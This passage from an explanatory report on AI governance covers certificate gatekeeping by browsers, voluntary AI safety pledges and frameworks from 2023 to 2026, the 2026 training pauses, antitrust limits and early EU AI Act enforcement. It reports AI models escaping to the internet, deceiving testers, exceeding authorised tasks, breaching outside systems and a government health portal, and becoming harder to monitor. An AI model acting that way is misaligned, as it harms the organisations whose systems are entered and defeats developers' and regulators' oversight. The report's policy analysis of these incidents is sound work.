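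Enforcing the certificate rules benefits browser makers too. Google's Gmail users were among DigiNotar's victims, and Chrome loses little when a certificate authority closes. Google has less reason to restrict tracking, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Apple, which depends far less on advertising, has blocked most tracking cookies (the small files that identify a browser to advertisers) in Safari by default since 2020. Google planned to remove them from Chrome but abandoned the plan in 2025. Self-interest may not fully explain that decision, since Britain's competition regulator had worried that the plan would strengthen Google against other advertising companies.

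### Private judges

In a comment under Mozilla's 2011 announcement, Ken Dawber objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and harming DigiNotar's innocent customers without due process. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place on Mozilla's list and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

That answer is weaker coming from Google. Most people use Chrome, so a certificate authority that Chrome rejects cannot stay in business by being trusted only in other browsers. Google has also run its own certificate authority since 2017, which competes with the ones it judges. There is no good evidence that Google removed Symantec or Entrust to help that business, but neither company had an independent body to appeal to. Both did get published reasons, a public discussion and several months' notice, which is more than many private gatekeepers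 offer.

The European Union has tried to limit this power with a 2024 regulation that requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that member states have approved, with limited room to refuse. Browser makers and hundreds of security researchers objected that a government could use an approved authority for spying. Fina's record gives their objection some support. Fina was an approved provider in the EU, but neither Chrome nor Firefox trusted it, so its false certificates could not have fooled their users. Browser makers have so far judged authorities more strictly than governments have, though governments are more accountable to the public than Google is.

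### Possible gatekeepers for AI models

Cloud providers look like the nearest equivalent to browser makers, because large AI developers need a lot of computing power and rent much of it. But a provider that cut off a developer would lose one of its biggest customers. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so they would be judging their competitors. A developer that rents from several providers could move some of its work if only one of them objected.

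In January 2019 Apple disciplined Facebook by revoking a certificate that Facebook's internal iPhone apps needed. Facebook had used the certificate to distribute an app that collected data from members of the public, including teenagers. The internal apps stopped working until Apple restored the certificate about a day later. But an AI developer removed from an app store would lose only some of its customers, because people can also reach its model through a website and businesses connect to it directly.

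Insurers have a better motive, since they pay when things go wrong. They could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But rich developers can currently do without insurance, and in late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests they found the risk hard to price. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would give insurers more influence, though no policy is likely to cover the worst disasters in full.

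Large buyers, such as banks, hospitals and governments, can refuse a model without anyone's permission, and they suffer directly if it leaks their records or gives bad advice. They have less reason to care about harm to strangers, such as the model helping someone build a weapon. A single buyer also matters less to a developer than Chrome does to a certificate authority, so buyers would have to agree on common terms.

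All four would need something to check, and a model's safety is harder to test than a web certificate. European standards bodies have been working on technical standards for AI that may supply some of the tests. Timing is also a problem, because a browser can reject a bad certificate at its next update, but no gatekeeper can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

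Cloud providers and large buyers could still borrow the idea of public logs by refusing any new model without a dated public record of which tests an outside team had run on that exact version. Anyone could check that the record existed, but judging whether the tests were good enough would take an expert.

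## Voluntary safety pledges by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

No gatekeeper has yet made an AI developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Governments have mostly asked for promises instead. Large developers made promises to the White House in 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026, and they have also written their own safety frameworks. None of these promises carried a legal penalty when the companies made them, although California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

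### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outsiders, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them has the model. Other commitments were to label AI-generated images and sound, reward people who report flaws, and publish reports on what each model can do.

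None of the eight named a test result that would stop a release. A company could find that its model was dangerous, report this, and arguably still release it without breaking a commitment.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores the 16 companies on evidence they had published themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 per cent.

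The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but its own company scores rule out a figure that high.)

A zero in this study means that a company published no evidence, which does not prove that it broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company has good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Some points were also easy to earn. Companies that made no image or sound models got full marks for labelling their output, and all 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise.

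The study cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving a US government institute access to their models for testing, which is a better sign of change. No other company earned the point for sharing information with the government.

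### Seoul and the safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In these frameworks, the companies promise that if tests show a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, they will have certain safeguards in place before they release the model, and in some cases before they continue training it.

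At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This went much further than the 2023 commitments, because it could require a company to give up a product. But each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

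Twelve companies had published a safety framework by March 2025, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready by the Paris deadline, and the draft covered future models but not the one xAI was selling. The company gave itself three months to finish the framework but took six.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish details of the safety tests until weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety promises it made in Seoul. Google had called the first release experimental and said it was keeping its commitments. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether Google had broken its promises, and there was no penalty if it had.

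### How companies rewrote their frameworks

AI developers can revise the safety rules they write for themselves, and many of their changes have loosened their promises, particularly when a rival is less careful. Some revision is sensible, because the early frameworks relied on untried tests and new risks have appeared since.

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a wider exception, which said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral promise to pause and promised instead to publish regular reports on its models'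 risks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors went ahead. The company also argued that its tests often gave unclear answers, and that no single firm could meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

The other leading developers have similar clauses. In its February 2025 framework, Google made its adoption of the safeguards depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, has a less obvious version. Its test is whether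 a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta's model would no longer meet that test once a rival had released an equally dangerous one.

These clauses have some justification, because once a reckless company has released a dangerous model, a careful one protects few people by withholding its own and loses customers to the reckless company. But every developer can reason this way, and each decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, so the promise lasts only as long as the least careful competitor keeps it. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states over young users has the opposite kind of clause, under which Meta's duties become stricter when its rivals accept equivalent ones.

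Frameworks have still changed what companies do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards in its framework, which cost money and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the security part of those safeguards, dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights.

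### The White House accord

The third set of promises began with a conversation at a state dinner in September 2026. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and afterwards circulated a one-page draft of an industry pledge. AT&T had once similarly supplied the checklist for its own settlement.

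President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia, and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither signed. Both develop their own models and rent computing power to other developers, so the accord does not cover an important part of the industry.

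Each signer agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for help with weapons and for breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
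4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text leaves room for Congress to turn the measures into law later.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Read the deal*. Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid depends on companies believing that the regulator will escalate if persuasion fails, but Trump's promise had indicated to them that he would not.

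His officials have since sounded firmer. In October a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman said the trigger was an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

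The original accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have a committee of independent directors meet by then to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

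These dates are an improvement, since outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. But the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An audit that takes a year could easily describe a model that the company has already replaced. Models are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The companies have set no penalty for breaking the pledges and can withdraw from them, as investment banks could from the SEC's voluntary programme.

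The four layers resemble the system that checks company accounts, with its internal controls, outside auditor and committee of independent directors. They lack a public body to inspect the auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Another auditor argues similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that stand to gain from a market in credible audits, but they are probably right, since only competitors reviewed Enron's auditor.

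Anthropic has gone further than the accord by inviting outside evaluators to work with roughly the same access as an employee. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether this will amount to meaningful oversight. The evaluators could learn far more than PwC did about Facebook, but Anthropic admits them voluntarily and can ask them to leave.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

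OpenAI and Anthropic also began to hold back some of their work while they were signing and revising pledges. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It stopped training and testing its most capable models altogether from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that this training now takes place without a live internet connection.

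During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

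On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as part of a sequel to Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown.

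Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues, including much of the work that would have followed the training run. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the delay.

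Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between finishing a new frontier model and using it to help build more capable ones. AI models do a growing share of AI research, so each wait slightly delays the next generation, and the delays add up. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. They also estimate that a repeated two-week wait would have more effect than a single six-week delay. The estimates have wide margins, and the forecasters themselves want AI research to pause as soon as possible.

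The delay in dangerous capabilities is also only one measure of what Anthropic gave up. Amodei said his aim was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks may help more with those than with slowing the race. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models' capabilities to safety work.

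### Why the companies held back

OpenAI's September pause has the clearest cause. A model got onto the internet when it should not have, and the company stopped work to fix the problem. A factory might stop a production line after an accident for the same reason, even without a regulator.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, but the decision also partly served its commercial interests. Businesses do not want to buy a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's reputation was at risk because one of its agents had breached an Australian government health portal in June. The company gave up an autumn release but had a replacement on sale about a month later. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were popular with customers but dangerous to third parties.

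Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by an accident or a product flaw. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. But Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and repeated incidents can change what a company considers safe enough. Better security for model weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft.

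Conviction probably played a part. Amodei has argued for slowing down since September, and Anthropic delayed the run nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause. But a company that acts on conviction will hold back only as much as its leaders think necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause and argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland believes that making them that small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. If Amodei is too optimistic, his company will probably not hold back for long enough.

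Staff are another likely influence. In November *Axios* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest models. Amodei describes using the job market to put pressure on other developers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's flattering account of his own firm, but the mechanism is plausible because few people can build these models, and a developer that loses them may lose its lead.

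There is little sign that fear of punishment caused any of these delays. No law required them, and neither company cited a pledge to the government as its reason. But OpenAI applied its own standards to GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests written standards help once a company's leaders want to follow them.

### The limit that competition law sets

A developer that slows down alone risks losing ground. Developers could avoid this by slowing down together, but American competition law makes that legally dangerous. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals that agree to produce less, because cartels raise prices that way. An agreement to train fewer models or release them later would look much like a cartel's agreement to cut output.

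Good intentions may not be a defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that competitors could not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous, since that question was for Congress.

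An administration's informal approval would not protect the companies either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that such approval gave them no immunity. The President signed the 2026 accord, but the companies that signed it would still be taking a legal risk if they used their regular meetings to discuss release dates.

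Each company can legally slow down on its own, and similar decisions by several companies do not by themselves prove an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will probably struggle to prove this from public statements alone, particularly as OpenAI and Anthropic later stopped work at different times and gave different reasons. But even a weak lawsuit can force companies to hand over internal messages, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the loss, so cautious lawyers may advise against conversations that would have been legal.

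Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in effect that they did not need to wait for one. Altman has a point about much of the work, since companies can publish research, report incidents and develop common tests without agreeing to limit what they produce. The waiver matters more for the promises that the loosened frameworks call for, in which each company holds back if the others do.

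In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements between AI developers should be exempt from antitrust law. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is good reason for caution, because with so few leading developers, a private agreement to slow down could also spare them the expense of competing while customers paid the same for models that improved less. An exemption could require officials to approve each agreement and attend the meetings. The US government used a law of this type in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

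Guidance would be quicker to issue, but it would protect the companies less. The Justice Department can tell them in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. That assurance does not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers.

Developers can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to government, even by competitors who stand to gain. Amodei's proposals include a mandatory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every American frontier developer. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The wait would not apply to developers in China, whose models Amodei estimates are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases.

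## The European Union's AI Act and its first months of enforcement

Several promises that AI developers made voluntarily in Washington and Seoul are legal duties in the European Union. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers, demand changes and impose fines. The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, so an American developer can avoid them only by giving up the European market.

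### What the Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

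Developers of the most advanced models have further duties, because the Act treats these models as posing a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the group.

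A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per model weight for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of training text would need 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

A company whose model exceeds the threshold must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it. These duties are much like the White House commitments of 2023, but they are mandatory. They are also nearly as vague, because the Act does not specify the tests or the acceptable level of risk.

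### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice supplies some of the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Some of these contributors complained that developers had too much influence. The code was due in May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

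The code's safety chapter requires a developer to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, along with a report on the risks of each new model. The developer must normally use outside evaluators, but can go without if it looks for qualified ones and finds none. It must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does in a voluntary framework, but the AI Office can now ask whether it followed the framework it submitted.

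Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point, since the Act does not require outside evaluators or set a five-day deadline. But somebody has to decide what the Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" risks means in practice, and Meta must still meet that duty.

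Signing the code mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. The Commission focuses on whether signatories are following the code, while a company that has not signed must show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when setting fines. A developer that leaves the code remains under the Act and probably gets more attention from the AI Office, whereas a British newspaper loses almost nothing by leaving its regulator.

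### From a request to a fine

The Commission's powers become more severe in steps:

1. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer for documents and other information by a set date.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
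3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a demand for changes. The maximum is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

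The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before any of the first three steps. If the company offers during talks about the third step to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This process resembles Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to send a company its preliminary findings before fining it, and to allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an urgent case, the Commission can act much sooner and keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent violation.

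Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion, or eleven days' revenue. The American privacy penalty of 2019 was three times as large a share of the company's revenue. Because the ceiling is based on the previous year's revenue, it is low for a company that is growing fast. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $390 million, although investors valued the company at more than a trillion dollars.

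A year's withdrawal from the European market would cost a developer more than the largest fine if the model's European sales made up more than 3 per cent of the developer's revenue. But the withdrawal would also hurt many European businesses, much as thousands of websites would have suffered if browsers had rejected Symantec's certificates overnight. A recall would also have little effect on copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

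### Cost and secrecy

Technology companies complain that European rules are too burdensome. This complaint is stronger for small firms than for the largest developers, which spend so much on training a model that the paperwork is a minor expense. Delay is a bigger burden for large developers. When Google signed the code, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said that steps that slowed approvals or exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

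The concern about secrecy is reasonable. The Commission can demand a model's weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. That prevents the developer from learning how the evaluators test its model, but removes a way to notice if somebody steals the model. The procedural rules require the experts to have security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. They also tell the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, which should help avoid the conflict of interest that Enron's auditor had.

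Developers may have another reason to keep their training data secret, because authors and publishers could use the details in copyright lawsuits. Many companies have published only a cursory summary of their data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Late standards and postponed rules

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, which help make decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, education and policing. These rules were to apply from August 2026, and companies would be able to show compliance by following technical standards. The Commission had asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and in late 2025 were aiming for the end of 2026.

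In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused. In September Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still opposed a delay, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, saying that consultations during 2025 had revealed difficulties in putting the Act into practice.

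Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). From 2 December 2026, it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

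The delay had a good practical justification. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what the law required and perhaps rebuild its system when the standards arrived, which would have been hardest for small firms. But many civil-society groups called the wider package of changes a rollback of fundamental rights, and people whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job or a loan must now wait 16 months longer for protection. Virkkunen herself had warned that delays could undermine legal certainty, because companies that prepared on time learn that the date may move.

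Companies also send staff to the committees that write the standards, so they can influence the pace of the work. The Commission's original proposal tied the new date to when the standards were ready, which would have given those companies a reason to work slowly. The final law is better because it uses fixed dates.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, although companies had asked the EU to delay these too. Developers can rely on the code of practice until a European standard replaces it. In September 2026, leading developers were pushing for industry to lead the writing of safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Developers know the most about the subject, but a standard they controlled could be weaker than the code.

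### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many of the questions were about copyright. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

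The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it.

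OpenAI and Anthropic got particular attention because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, according to an official quoted by Euronews. They also supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

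In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation, withdrawal or fine under these powers. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and this one has already obliged two companies to answer questions. But nobody outside the Commission and those companies knows how good the answers were, or whether either company changed its practices as a result. The AI Office can also now demand access to models, which was still voluntary in May. At that time, Regnier said that OpenAI had offered access but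 that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, KFGO reported.

### Does the Act cover testing?

The Act may not apply to the incidents that prompted the questions. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, it exempts models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

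A reasonable answer to the lawyers is that the Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered every test, much of that duty would have no effect. The Commission's position is also stronger if a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and a case there could take years.

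A developer could also keep its strongest model for its own use. The Act's preamble suggests that a model does not count as being on the market if it is used purely inside a company and does not affect customers or other people's rights. The company could then develop it largely outside the Act, although a model that escapes from a laboratory can do harm even if it is never sold.

### Who checks the answers

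In November three civil-society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify what companies say about, for example, their computing power and test results. The complaint is largely fair, although the Act gives the AI Office the right to check. Regulators also had the power to check Silicon Valley Bank's revised assumptions about its customers, but the bank failed before they made it fix the problem.

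The AI Office may have too few staff to do much checking. In July it had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the campaign group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office more work, because it now supervises products that a developer builds on its own model.

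The AI Office is not unusually small for the number of leading developers, given that the SEC had only about 25 people to supervise five investment banks before 2008. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the office's safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (quoted by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October on models that escape human control. It also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help more than many extra inspectors would, because employees know which of their company's answers are incomplete.

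Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She is probably right about concentrating, because the office is small. Questioning 30 companies about copyright may be useful to authors, but reading the replies leaves staff less time for the companies with the most capable models.

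### The record under the Digital Services Act

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives some idea of what to expect from the AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Commission has enforced it directly since August 2023. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide revenue, twice the AI Act's. The Commission opened its first case, against the social network X, in December 2023. By the end of 2025 it had opened cases against at least ten services, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

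The Commission took much longer to finish its cases. It imposed no fines in the first year. In December 2025, two years after opening its case against X, it issued its first fine, of €120 million, for a misleading system of verified accounts, a poor public record of advertisements, and obstructing researchers. It left the harder questions about illegal content and disinformation for later. In July 2026, in a case begun in March 2024, it ordered the shopping site AliExpress to submit a plan for complying by 20 October (Sorainen (2026)).

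Christoph argues that the early cases still made platforms take the law more seriously. That may be true, but it is hard to know what the platforms would have done without those cases.

The best result came from a much quicker threat. In April 2024 the Commission said it intended to suspend a feature of the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had not assessed whether it could be addictive. TikTok suspended the feature two days later, and by August it had made a binding promise to keep it out of the EU. The company had only just launched the feature, so it lost relatively little by giving it up.

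Two years is longer than most AI models stay among the most capable, so a fine that took as long as the X case would usually concern a model the company had already replaced. The power to block a release quickly is more promising, but blocking a major model would be a much bigger step than stopping a rewards scheme.

The Commission can also use the platform law against an AI product that is part of a large platform. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok, xAI's chatbot, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the network.

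### Pressure from Washington

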